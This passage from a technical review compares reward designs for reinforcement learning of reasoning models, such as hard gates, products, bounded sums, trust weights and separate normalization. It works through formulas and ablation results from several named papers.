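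They attribute this to the first stage establishing sound search habits, which the outcome reward can then reinforce. A policy that had learned to guess would have fewer such habits to reinforce. If this holds more widely, developers could use an expensive judge briefly and then switch to a cheap verifier.

The paper reports identical scores on five of six benchmarks after one and three passes of HaPRL training on 400 questions, so one set of figures may be a copying error. However, two further runs of the whole experiment gave similar results, and the average gains over the three runs were 5.83 and 0.88 points.

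### Multiplying several conditions

*SAIL-RL* extends the product to a further condition, whether the model was right to reason at length at all. The full reward is

R = 0.9 × (D × T × c) + 0.1 × F

D is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs extended reasoning. T is the average of three yes-or-no checks by a judge model: whether the reasoning is logically coherent, whether it agrees with the image and known facts, and whether the answer follows from it. *c* is the outcome reward, and F is 1 if the format is correct.

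A correct answer that passes two of the three checks, with the right decision and format, earns 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the model reaches a correct answer through sound reasoning but the question was labeled as simple, D is 0 and the reward is 0.1, the same as for a wrong answer in the right format. Each condition added to a product creates another way for a correct answer to be scored as a failure.

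The researchers compared the product with an equally weighted average of D, T and *c*. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the answer reward without the reasoning score. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of reasoning about images.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Equal average | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 |

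The same kind of score was associated with lower accuracy when it was averaged into the reward and higher accuracy when it was multiplied into it. Supporters of the gate would predict this, but the equal average is a weak baseline. When the decision is right, it gives a wrong answer with perfect reasoning the same reward, 2/3, as a correct answer with worthless reasoning. A plain sum with a small weight on reasoning would have been a fairer comparison.

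MathVision accuracy was 49.6% when the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts and 47.5% when it gave scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers attribute the difference to noise, because a judge can't consistently distinguish a 0.7 from a 0.8.

### Does a gate make training less noisy?

Some supporters also offer a mathematical argument. GRPO estimates the best direction for each update from a small sample of rollouts, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a gated score reduces this variance and so speeds up learning. Their score measures how concise a solution is and counts only when the answer is correct.

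Let *g* be the update direction under the outcome reward and Δ the change that the conciseness score makes to it. The variance of the new direction is

Var(g + Δ) = Var(g) + Var(Δ) + 2Cov(g, Δ)

The proof assumes that conciseness and correctness are positively correlated, so the covariance is positive when the score has a positive weight. But then every term on the right is positive or zero, and the variance increases. The reduction in the proof comes from setting the weight *a* to the value that minimizes the variance, and that value is negative.

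For example, suppose Var(g) = 1, Var(Δ) = a² and Cov(g, Δ) = 0.3a. The variance is then 1 + a² + 0.6a, which is 2.6 at a = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.91 at a = −0.3. A negative weight would give correct solutions a higher reward for being long-winded. Wang and colleagues used positive weights of 1 and 0.5 in their experiments.

If the correlation were negative, a positive weight could reduce the variance, but only if the weight were small. With Cov(g, Δ) = −0.3a, the variance is lowest at a = 0.3, and at a = 1 it is 1.4, which is higher than without the score. Gating makes a negative correlation unlikely, because the gated score is 0 whenever the answer is wrong and so tends to be high when correctness is high.

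GRPO's normalization is also a problem for the argument. It gives the advantages in any mixed group a variance of 1, whatever the rewards were, so a gate can't reduce the variance and changes only how the advantages are distributed among the rollouts. In a group where every answer is correct, the gated score raises the variance from 0 to 1.

The claim about faster learning depends on the claim about variance. It also compares an upper limit on the gradient under one reward with the actual gradient under another, without proving that the first is smaller. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer a gate.

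In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 39.3% with GRPO and 42.5% with the gated conciseness score, which also made responses about 20% shorter. Accuracy fell on two of the benchmarks, and most of the average gain came from a set of 40 competition problems, of which the model solved 22 instead of 17. Replacing the gate with a weighted sum reduced accuracy on validation problems by 9.8% in relative terms.

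### When no answer is correct

The main objection to a hard gate is that it gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HaPRL has this problem, and *SCOPE-RL* takes it as the starting point for its method.

The quality score also has no effect when only one answer in the group is correct, with one exception. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct and earns some reward *r*, while the others earn 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct rollout has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, whatever the value of *r*. The exception is a quality score of 0 under a pure product, which makes all eight rewards 0.

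To rank correct answers, the score needs at least two of them. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of that in a group of G is

1 − (1 − p)^G − Gp(1 − p)^(G−1)

The first subtracted term is the probability of no correct answer, and the second is the probability of exactly one. For groups of eight, the probabilities are as follows.

| Success rate p | No correct answer | Exactly one | Two or more |
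|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 33.6% | 49.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.5% |

On a problem that the policy solves one time in 20, the quality score affects about one group in 17. A gated score would also have had no correct answers to score on most DAPO-MATH prompts, where Agrawal and colleagues' small model earned no reward. ReCode's results partly fit this pattern. GRPO and ReCode each solved 9.7% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems, and ReCode did better only on the easy and medium ones.

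### Opening the gate with examples or easier problems

The usual remedy is to train the policy on worked examples before reinforcement learning. *SAIL-RL* used 400,000 examples written with the help of a stronger model. This stage raised its 8-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 39.3 to 52.1. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 59.3, so almost two-thirds of the improvement came before the gated reward was used.

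Wang and colleagues found that two of their models needed training on examples before training with the gated reward. Llama3.1-8B averaged 10.9% accuracy when trained directly with the gated reward, 14.3% when trained on examples alone, and 16.4% when trained on examples and then with the gated reward. They suspect that, without the examples, the model had trouble following the required format.

Examples usually come from a stronger model, and training on them can do harm. In HaPRL's main experiments, this training stage lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 8.7 points. A gentler version avoided most of the loss for Qwen3-VL-4B. It used more of the examples, ignored any steps beyond the allowed number and stopped after two passes through the data instead of five.

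Another approach is to change the problems. SAIL-RL removed those that its model always or never solved, which keeps the gate open but excludes the hardest problems from training. Presenting problems from easy to hard, which helped in Qasim and colleagues' work on derivatives, saves the hardest ones for later. Both methods require an estimate of difficulty, which changes as the policy improves.

### Partial credit first, quality second

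A third remedy rewards progress toward the answer. In SCOPE-RL, a stronger model prepares a chain of sub-questions for each problem in advance. The policy first tries the original problem eight times. If fewer than half of its answers are correct, it tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt, and a verifier checks each answer. The policy never sees the reference answers.

Half of the reward is for sub-questions and half is for the final answer. A sub-question counts only if all the earlier ones are also correct, so the policy gets no credit for lucky guesses after a mistake. With four sub-questions, a rollout that gets the first two right, the third wrong and the fourth right earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25 for its sub-questions. If all four are right but the final answer is wrong, it earns 0.5. A rollout with a wrong final answer can therefore earn a reward at this stage, but only for results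 that a program has checked.

The second stage returns to the original problems and uses a gated quality score. A judge labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and short solutions with a high share of useful steps score higher. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DAPO-MATH.

| Training | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per response |
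|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| Partial credit only | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Partial credit, then gated quality | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Both rewards mixed from the start | 60.98% | 65.86% | 6,518 |

Partial credit brought almost all of the gain in accuracy. The gated score added half a point and made responses 16% shorter. On another training set, it added 2.4 points. In both cases the second stage also added training, which may explain some of the difference. Mixing the two rewards from the start lowered accuracy by more than five points, which the researchers attribute to penalizing imperfect reasoning before there were enough correct answers to compare.

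This method requires extra preparation and computation. A model has to write the sub-questions, the researchers have to filter out chains that reveal the answer, and every hard problem needs a second set of rollouts. A version that used fixed difficulty labels took less work but reached only 58.88%.

The gated stage also seems to narrow the range of problems the policy can solve with many attempts. On one half of AIME 2025, the policy solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once in 128 tries after the first stage, but only 12 after the second. The researchers recommend stopping after the partial-credit stage when developers plan to sample many answers per problem.

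## The case for a smooth gate or a bounded sum

SCOPE-RL's gains from partial credit fit a broader objection that the hard gate discards information. The gate gives no signal in groups with no correct answer, and it scores a near miss no higher than gibberish.

People who raise this objection still want correctness to dominate. Some would open the gate gradually as the answer gets closer to the right one. Others would let the quality score count for every answer, but bound it so that a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one.

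### The Qwen2.5-Math formula

The bounded sum goes back to 2024 and Alibaba's mathematics models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, computed the reward as

r = σ(0.5s) + (c − 1)

The first term is the quality score *q*. The bracket is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer earns *q*, between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns *q* − 1, between −1 and 0.

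The reward can be rearranged as *c* + *q* − 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the constant −1 and leaves the plain sum with a mixing weight of 1. A wrong answer with *q* = 1 would tie with a correct answer with *q* = 0, but the sigmoid keeps *q* strictly between 0 and 1, so every correct answer still outranks every wrong one.

The prime-number problem shows the effect in a mixed group. Suppose the reward model gives 4 to rollout A, the sound solution, and −2 to D, which reached 77 by luck. It gives 2 to B, whose only mistake was counting 1 as a prime, and 0 to C.

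| Rollout | Answer | Score s | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| D | correct | −2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B | wrong | 2 | −0.27 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −0.50 | −1.12 | −1.00 |

Training still reinforces the lucky answer, but only a third as strongly as before, and it discourages B less than C.

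The guarantee covers only the order of the rewards. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer's rewards is 1 plus the correct answer's *q* minus the wrong answer's *q*, which can shrink to almost nothing. If D had scored −8 and B had scored 8, their rewards would be 0.018 and −0.018. Their advantages would be −0.16 and −0.23, so training would discourage both, and the verifier's verdict would have little effect on either.

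In a group of four wrong answers with scores of 2, 0, −1 and −3, the outcome reward and the hard gate give each answer an advantage of zero. The bounded sum gives them advantages of 1.42, 0.26, −0.35 and −1.33. It therefore reinforces the highest-scoring wrong answer nearly as strongly as the sound solution in the mixed group, which may be good or bad depending on what the score measures.

### What the score had learned

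Yang and colleagues wanted feedback on the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps, but they trained the reward model on solutions labeled by their final answers. They sampled six solutions to each of 618,000 problems, labeled those with the right answer positive and the rest negative, and trained the model to score positives above negatives. A solution like D, which reaches the right answer because its three errors cancel, counted as a positive example.

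Each training pair contained one correct solution and one wrong one, so the score's ranking within either group is a by-product of training. That ranking is all the score adds to the verifier. It may still be useful, since a wrong solution that looks like a correct one has often gone wrong late, but it could equally reflect style.

The model's scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Using them to choose among eight answers from the finished 1.5-billion-parameter policy gave an average accuracy of 64.5% on seven English benchmarks, compared with 60.6% for a majority vote. For the 72-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 70.8% and 70.2%. The gain was smaller for the stronger policy, although training against the same scores may also have made them less informative.

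Tao and colleagues keep rewards in narrow bands around 0 and 1. Unlike the Qwen2.5-Math formula, this keeps the gap between correct and wrong answers wide, even in the minority of mixed groups where their reward model ranks rollouts badly. But if every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the differences within even a narrow band up to full size.

### Few groups without a correct answer

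Qwen2.5-Math is weaker evidence for learning from failed groups than its formula suggests, because the researchers removed most of the problems that would have produced such groups. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problem only if two to five were correct. They believed that a model with fewer than two correct answers lacked the basic ability to learn from the problem. This left 66,000 problems, and the policy answered each one 32 times during training.

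At a success rate of 25%, all 32 answers are wrong in about one of every 10,000 groups. Some harder problems will have passed the filter, because eight samples give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 5% has about a 6% chance of passing, and about one in five of its groups would then contain no correct answer. Still, the formula must have worked mainly on mixed groups, in which the verifier already provides a signal.

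The selected problems also came from the reward model's training set. That model had seen labeled solutions to each of them, so its scores were probably more reliable on them than on new problems. The evaluation compares finished models with one another and with competitors, so it doesn't isolate the score's contribution.

Alibaba's next generation of models, Qwen3, seems to have dropped the formula. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training reasoning with GRPO on 3,995 problem-verifier pairs, and mentions no learned score at this stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The developers again chose problems that the starting model could learn from, and found that sampling many rollouts per problem helped. Both choices make groups without a correct answer rarer, so a score for wrong answers is needed less often.

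### A gate that opens with partial credit

A smooth gate needs a verifier that measures how close an answer is to the reference. In question answering, the F1 score can do this by measuring the overlap between their words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the policy answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both of the reference's words are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8, whereas an exact-match verifier would return 0.

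Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, builds a gate on this measure. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a text collection. With *F* for the F1 score and *b* for a rating of the search behavior, the reward is

R = F + Fσ(F) × b

The behavior rating *b* rises when the retrieved passages support the answer and falls with the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed search commands. Fixed rules compute the rating, with no learned score. Verma adopted the gate after a plain sum of the same terms failed.

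The middle column below gives Verma's values for the gate. The last column shows a straight line with the same endpoints.

| F1 score | Gate, Fσ(F) | Straight line, 0.731F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.366 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The two never differ by more than about 0.055. Since *F* lies between 0 and 1, the sigmoid factor ranges only from 0.5 to 0.731, so nearly all of the gating comes from multiplying by *F*.

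### Does smoothness matter?

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a hard one because it keeps the reward differentiable, which is supposed to make updates more stable, and because it gives graded credit to answers that are almost right.

The argument from differentiability doesn't hold, because policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward. The gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J = E[A × ∇log π]

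where π is the probability that the policy assigns to a rollout and A is the rollout's advantage. The derivative applies only to the probability. The reward enters through A as a plain number, and a number from a hard gate works as well as one from a smooth gate. The expected reward is also smooth under both, because it is a sum of fixed rewards weighted by probabilities that change smoothly with the model's parameters. F1 itself isn't smooth in any case, since it jumps whenever a word of the answer changes.

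Verma also correctly observes that gating removes the pressure toward good behavior on wrong answers. A hard gate does this too.

The smooth gate has the advantage of giving graded credit. Suppose two rollouts both give answers with an F1 score of 0.8, but one has a behavior rating of 0.4 and the other 0. The smooth gate is 0.552 at this F1 score, so the rewards are 1.02 and 0.80. A gate that opened only for exact matches would give both a reward of 0.80, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference in their searches.

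However, the smooth gate can rank a near miss above an exact answer. In the example, an exact answer with a behavior rating of 0 earns 1.00, less than the near miss with the better search. The hard gated bonus ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, provided the rating is never negative. The smooth gate guarantees this only if the behavior terms have small enough weights.

If the verifier returns only 0 or 1, Verma's smooth gate acts as a hard gate. It takes just two values, 0 and 0.731, and the reward becomes the gated bonus with a mixing weight of 0.731. This happens in mathematics, where one wrong answer is no closer to being right than another. Code allows a graded measure, the share of tests passed, but ReCode's hard gate did better than a gate that increased with that share.

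Verma's ablations don't show whether a smooth gate works better than a hard one. They include a run without a gate and a run with a constant gate, which did worst, but none with a hard threshold. A later table in the book even lists the search agent's working reward under "full gating (hard)". The measurements are also uncertain, since two evaluations of the best version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma presents as unresolved.

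The evidence for graded credit on the answer alone is better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a search agent with 0.8 billion parameters on three kinds of reward, with three random seeds each. The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when success was measured by exact match, and the F1 reward produced the gains. But partial credit isn't always enough. When Verma's larger agent received F1 as its only reward, it ended up making pointless searches, and training collapsed at around step 600.

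Partial credit also doesn't help a policy that gets nothing right. If F1 is close to 0 for almost every rollout, a smooth gate stays closed like any other. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends combining ungated and gated rewards. Rewards for valid commands and safe actions, and penalties for looping, apply whether or not the task succeeds. Rewards for efficiency go through a gate, which is graded while success is rare and becomes a hard gate once the policy succeeds some of the time.

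### A weight that depends on trust

Another approach keeps the sum but lowers the mixing weight when the score looks unreliable. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. Their reward is

R = c + γ × 0.3 × e^(−t/T) × q

where *t* is the current training step and *T* the total number of steps, 1,500. The quality score comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, which rates the whole chain of reasoning between 0 and 1 for logic, valid methods, errors, consistent language and redundancy. A larger model had supplied its 156,703 training examples.

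The trust weight γ compares the average quality score of the correct rollouts in a group, μ_c, with that of the wrong ones, μ_w:

- If μ_c is at least as high as μ_w, then γ = 1.
- If μ_c is lower, then γ = e^(μ_c − μ_w).

In one of the paper's examples, a response with an arithmetic error got a quality score of 0.7, higher than a correct response to the same question. Across the group, wrong answers scored about 0.3 higher on average than correct ones, and γ was 0.74. Finding γ takes no extra computation, because GRPO has already sampled the group.

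Both reductions are mild. The averages can differ by at most 1, so γ never falls below 0.37, even if the score ranks every rollout backwards. The exponential factor also ends at 0.37, so the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.11 over training.

They also fail in some cases. In the earlier group of eight, one answer is correct with *q* = 0.5, one is wrong with *q* = 0.9, and six are wrong with *q* = 0. The wrong answers average only 0.13, so the score looks trustworthy and γ stays at 1. At the start of training, the well-rated wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.24. Its reward falls below the group's mean only when the decay has brought the weight under 0.17, at about step 830. When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, neither factor has any effect, because the weight cancels out.

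### What the ablations found

Fan, Feng and colleagues removed the parts of this reward one at a time. The last column averages the six benchmarks that report percentages.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 68.2 |
| Sum with a constant weight of 0.3 | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 |
| Sum with decay | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
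| Sum with decay and trust weight | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| The same, with an untrained scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 68.5 |

The sum with a constant weight of 0.3 keeps correct answers ranked above wrong ones, but it did worse than the outcome reward alone on five of seven benchmarks, so preserving the order was not enough to make the score useful. On average, the decay added 1.7 points and the trust weight another 1.2. The full method lost almost two points with an untrained scorer, so training the scorer mattered about as much as the decay.

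Some of these differences may be chance. MathVista accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.2% when the researchers replaced the exponential decay with a straight line between the same two values. That drop is as large as the one from removing the trust weight, even though the two schedules never differ by more than 0.024 in the weight they give the score. However, the trust weight raised results on all seven benchmarks, which is some evidence that it helps.

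They also tried measuring trust by scoring each response three times and lowering the weight when the scores disagreed. This version reached 69.1% accuracy on MathVista. Disagreement could only lower the weight slightly, because three scores between 0 and 1 can't vary enough to push it below 0.8.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over gating because it didn't include a hard gate. Decay and trust both limit the score's influence, and limiting it helped. A hard gate would also have limited it, by removing the score from wrong answers altogether. The experiment supports limiting the score's influence, but it doesn't show that the policy learned anything from scores on wrong answers.

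### A multiplier instead of an added term

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) train a model to check users' messages against a list of written rules. For each rule, the model decides whether the message violates it and whether the case is hard enough to reason about first. A judge model rates the reasoning from 1 to 5.

The researchers considered adding this rating to the reward as a separate term, but made it a multiplier on the reward for the verdict. They wanted to distinguish a verdict that is correct because of sound reasoning from one that is correct despite unsound reasoning, which an added term can't do. The additive version also gave top-rated reasoning +1.5 and the worst kind of wrong verdict −1.25, so in raw values a response with both would have earned a net reward of +0.25.

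The multiplier is 0.5 for a rating of 1, 1 for a rating of 3 and 1.5 for a rating of 5. For a correct verdict, this is a weighted product with λ = 2/3 on a different scale. The multiplier is then limited so that good reasoning can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or raise the reward when the reasoning was unnecessary. The researchers check whether reasoning was necessary by having the model judge the same case again without it.

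| Verdict | Base reward | Rating of 5 | Rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only with reasoning | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Correct either way, hard case | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct either way, easy case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wrong either way | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| Wrong only with reasoning | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.875 |

A correct verdict with no reasoning earns 1.0. Without the limit, well-written but unnecessary reasoning would have earned up to 1.5, and the model would have learned to reason about everything.

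This design falls between a hard gate and a sum. It still gives wrong verdicts different rewards depending on their reasoning, but only by penalizing bad reasoning more heavily. When rewards are compared within a group, the design is closer to a sum than it looks. If every verdict in a group is wrong, those with acceptable reasoning get smaller penalties than the rest, so their rewards are above the group mean and training reinforces them.

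The ablation tested the judge and the comparison with unreasoned verdicts, separately and together. With the comparison alone, the F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 78.1, and the model applied reasoning to 25% of the rules. Adding the judge raised the score to 80.0 but also raised the share of rules reasoned about to 37%, so the gain may come from more reasoning as well as better reasoning.

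Without the comparison, the model soon reasoned about nearly every rule and its verdicts scored around 80, whether or not the reward included the judge's rating of its reasoning. The ablation removes the judge but doesn't test the multiplier against the added term, so the choice between those two rests on Kazemi Rad and colleagues' argument about incentives.

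## The case for keeping the two signals apart during normalization

A sum and a product both combine correctness and quality into a single reward before GRPO compares the rollouts. Some researchers argue that normalizing this combined reward can let either signal overwhelm the other. They recommend combining the signals only after normalization, or alternating between them.

If the quality score is added to the correctness reward with a small weight before normalization, it has little effect in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In all-correct groups, normalization cancels the weight, so tiny differences in quality count in full. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case from agent training. The software pooled up to 200 steps from about four attempts into one group, and a tiny reward for individual steps produced advantages of 5 to 9 in magnitude,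 compared with ±1 for correct and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

Combining the signals into a single number also loses information about how a rollout earned its reward. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two rollouts with the same weighted sum. For example, in a plain sum with λ = 2, a correct answer with *q* = 0.2 and a wrong one with *q* = 0.7 both earn 1.4. A hard gate prevents this particular tie because every wrong answer earns 0.

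### Normalizing each reward over the whole group

The simplest remedy is GDPO, in which Liu and colleagues standardize each reward separately within the group, add the results, and then standardize the sums over the whole training batch. This preserves more distinctions between rollouts, but it doesn't guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

To see why, suppose a judge finds the four solutions to the prime-number problem about equally good and gives 0.62 to A and C, 0.60 to D and 0.64 to B. Standardized correctness is +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. Standardized quality is 0 for A and C, −1.41 for D and +1.41 for B. The totals are +1 for A, +0.41 for B, −0.41 for D and −1 for C, so B, which is wrong, beats D, which is correct, because the judge scored it 0.04 higher. Adding the raw scores would have kept D far above B.

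Pronesti and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven mathematics benchmarks. GDPO averaged 37.6% and an equally weighted sum 37.5%, so separate normalization made practically no difference.

Separate normalization can also do serious harm. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a model with about 30 billion parameters on correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. With equal weights, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, shortened the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 55.9%. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily brought accuracy back to 70.0%. A gated reward with equal weights raised it to about 73.4%. Separate normalization gives every reward equal influence, which is a problem when the model can easily raise one of them by giving up on hard questions.

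### PAPO: one advantage for correctness, another for quality

Tan and colleagues combine separate normalization with a gate. Their method, PAPO, computes the advantage in three steps.

1. It standardizes correctness over all rollouts in the group, as GRPO does: A_out = (c − mean(c)) / std(c).
2. It standardizes the quality score over the correct rollouts only: A_proc = (q − mean(q)) / std(q). Wrong rollouts get 0 here, and so does everyone if the group has fewer than two correct answers.
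3. It adds the two: A = A_out + A_proc.

The table applies this to a group of eight in which the judge grades three correct answers 1 and a fourth 0.5.

| Rollouts | Outcome reward | Pure product | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, graded 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| One correct, graded 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.73 |
| Four wrong | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

The advantages of the better and worse correct answers differ by 1.08 under the pure product and by 2.31 under PAPO. PAPO also gives the worse correct answer a negative advantage, so training discourages it even though half the answers in the group were wrong.

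How often can this happen? If *k* of G rollouts are correct, each correct one has an outcome advantage of √((G − k)/k), and the lowest possible quality advantage among them is −√(k − 1). The total can therefore be negative whenever

k² > G

In a group of eight, this means three or more correct answers. Tan and colleagues regard this pressure as a benefit. They report that the minimum advantage among correct answers was about −1.49 during training, compared with 0 under the outcome reward.

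A correct answer can even fall below the wrong ones, if

k(k − 1)(G − k) > G²

For groups of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used, the left side never exceeds 60 and the right side is 64, so correct answers always rank above wrong ones. In larger groups, a correct answer can rank below the wrong ones. For example, in a group of 16 with twelve correct answers, eleven graded 1 and one graded 0.5, the correct answer graded 0.5 gets −2.74, while the wrong answers get −1.73.

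In an all-correct group, PAPO and the pure product give identical advantages because the outcome part is 0 and both methods standardize the same quality scores. PAPO therefore differs from a gated product almost only in mixed groups with at least two correct answers.

### What PAPO achieved

Tan and colleagues trained five models on 20,000 mathematics problems, split equally across five difficulty levels. A 20-billion-parameter judge from OpenAI graded the correct solutions. The table shows accuracy averaged over three training seeds. The baseline is GRPO with the outcome reward, except for Qwen3-4B, where it is DAPO.

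| Model | OlympiadBench, baseline | OlympiadBench, PAPO | Six benchmarks, baseline | Six benchmarks, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2 | 73.4 | 57.5 | 61.5 |

PAPO scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons, each of which covered one model on one benchmark. It scored lower in the other two, both with the smallest Qwen model. Its five-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench amounts to about 34 of the benchmark's 674 problems, which makes it much firmer evidence than the many published gains of one or two AIME problems. That gain is the difference between the best checkpoints of the two runs. GRPO's score peaked at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1,090, so the gap at the end was 8.3 points.

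Tan and colleagues link the gain to how many rollouts carry a learning signal. The share with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% under the outcome reward but stayed at about 44% under PAPO, so by the end roughly 80% more rollouts contributed to each update with PAPO. Its remaining zero-advantage rollouts presumably came from groups in which every answer was wrong, or every answer was correct and got the same grade.

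This can help explain why PAPO beats the outcome reward, but not why it beat the pure product in an ablation, because the product also restores the signal in all-correct groups. If the advantage over the product is real, it should come from the stronger quality signal in mixed groups.

The trained models also reason differently. One problem is to count the pairs of positive integers that satisfy x² − 8x + y² + 4y = 5. The policy trained on the outcome reward found the valid pair (1, 2) but rejected it, writing that 1 is "not a positive integer in the context of the circle's radius". The PAPO policy counted all four pairs. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of the PAPO responses included a check of the answer, compared with 22.7% under the outcome reward.

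### VeriGate: process scores only when every answer is wrong

PAPO still gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate for these groups. It leaves GRPO unchanged in mixed groups and ignores all-correct groups because the policy can already solve those problems. It uses a process reward model only when all the answers are wrong, which is the opposite of a gated bonus, where the reasoning score counts only if the answer is correct.

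VeriGate doesn't reduce the step scores to one number per solution. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

credit of step j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where *r* is a step's score and S is the number of steps. The method then standardizes these credits over all steps of all rollouts in the group, and every token in a step gets that step's advantage. Here is a small example with two wrong rollouts of three steps each.

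| Step | Rollout 1: score | Credit | Advantage | Rollout 2: score | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |

Training reinforces the two good steps of rollout 1 and discourages the step that went wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if a habit of the policy raises every credit in a group by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same positive factor. They present this as protection against reward hacking, but the proof doesn't cover a habit that raises every step score by the same amount. Credits are sums of step scores, so if a habit adds 0.1 to each score, the first step of a ten-step solution gains 1.0 in credit and the first step of a three-step solution gains 0.3. Summing positive scores also favors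 longer solutions. Ten mediocre steps at 0.5 give the first step a credit of 5, while three strong steps at 0.9 give it a credit of 2.7.

### VeriGate's gains in points

According to the abstract, VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. Those figures are averages of relative gains, and the same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is low. The table shows the results for the larger model.

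| Benchmark | GRPO | VeriGate | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 50% |
| AMC | 42.17 | 45.78 | 3.61 | 9% |
| GSM8K | 92.33 | 92.33 | 0 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 61.67 | 62.33 | 0.66 | 1% |
| MinervaMath | 18.38 | 20.22 | 1.84 | 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.67 | 31.00 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Average | 41.98 | 43.61 | 1.63 | 12% |

The AIME result is three problems solved out of thirty instead of two, and that one extra problem accounts for about 70% of the headline figure. For the smaller model, the average rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and more than two-thirds of the increase came from AMC, another small set of competition problems.

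The ablations with the smaller model are more informative. These are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO with the outcome reward | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without adding up later steps | 25.3 |
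| VeriGate | 27.8 |

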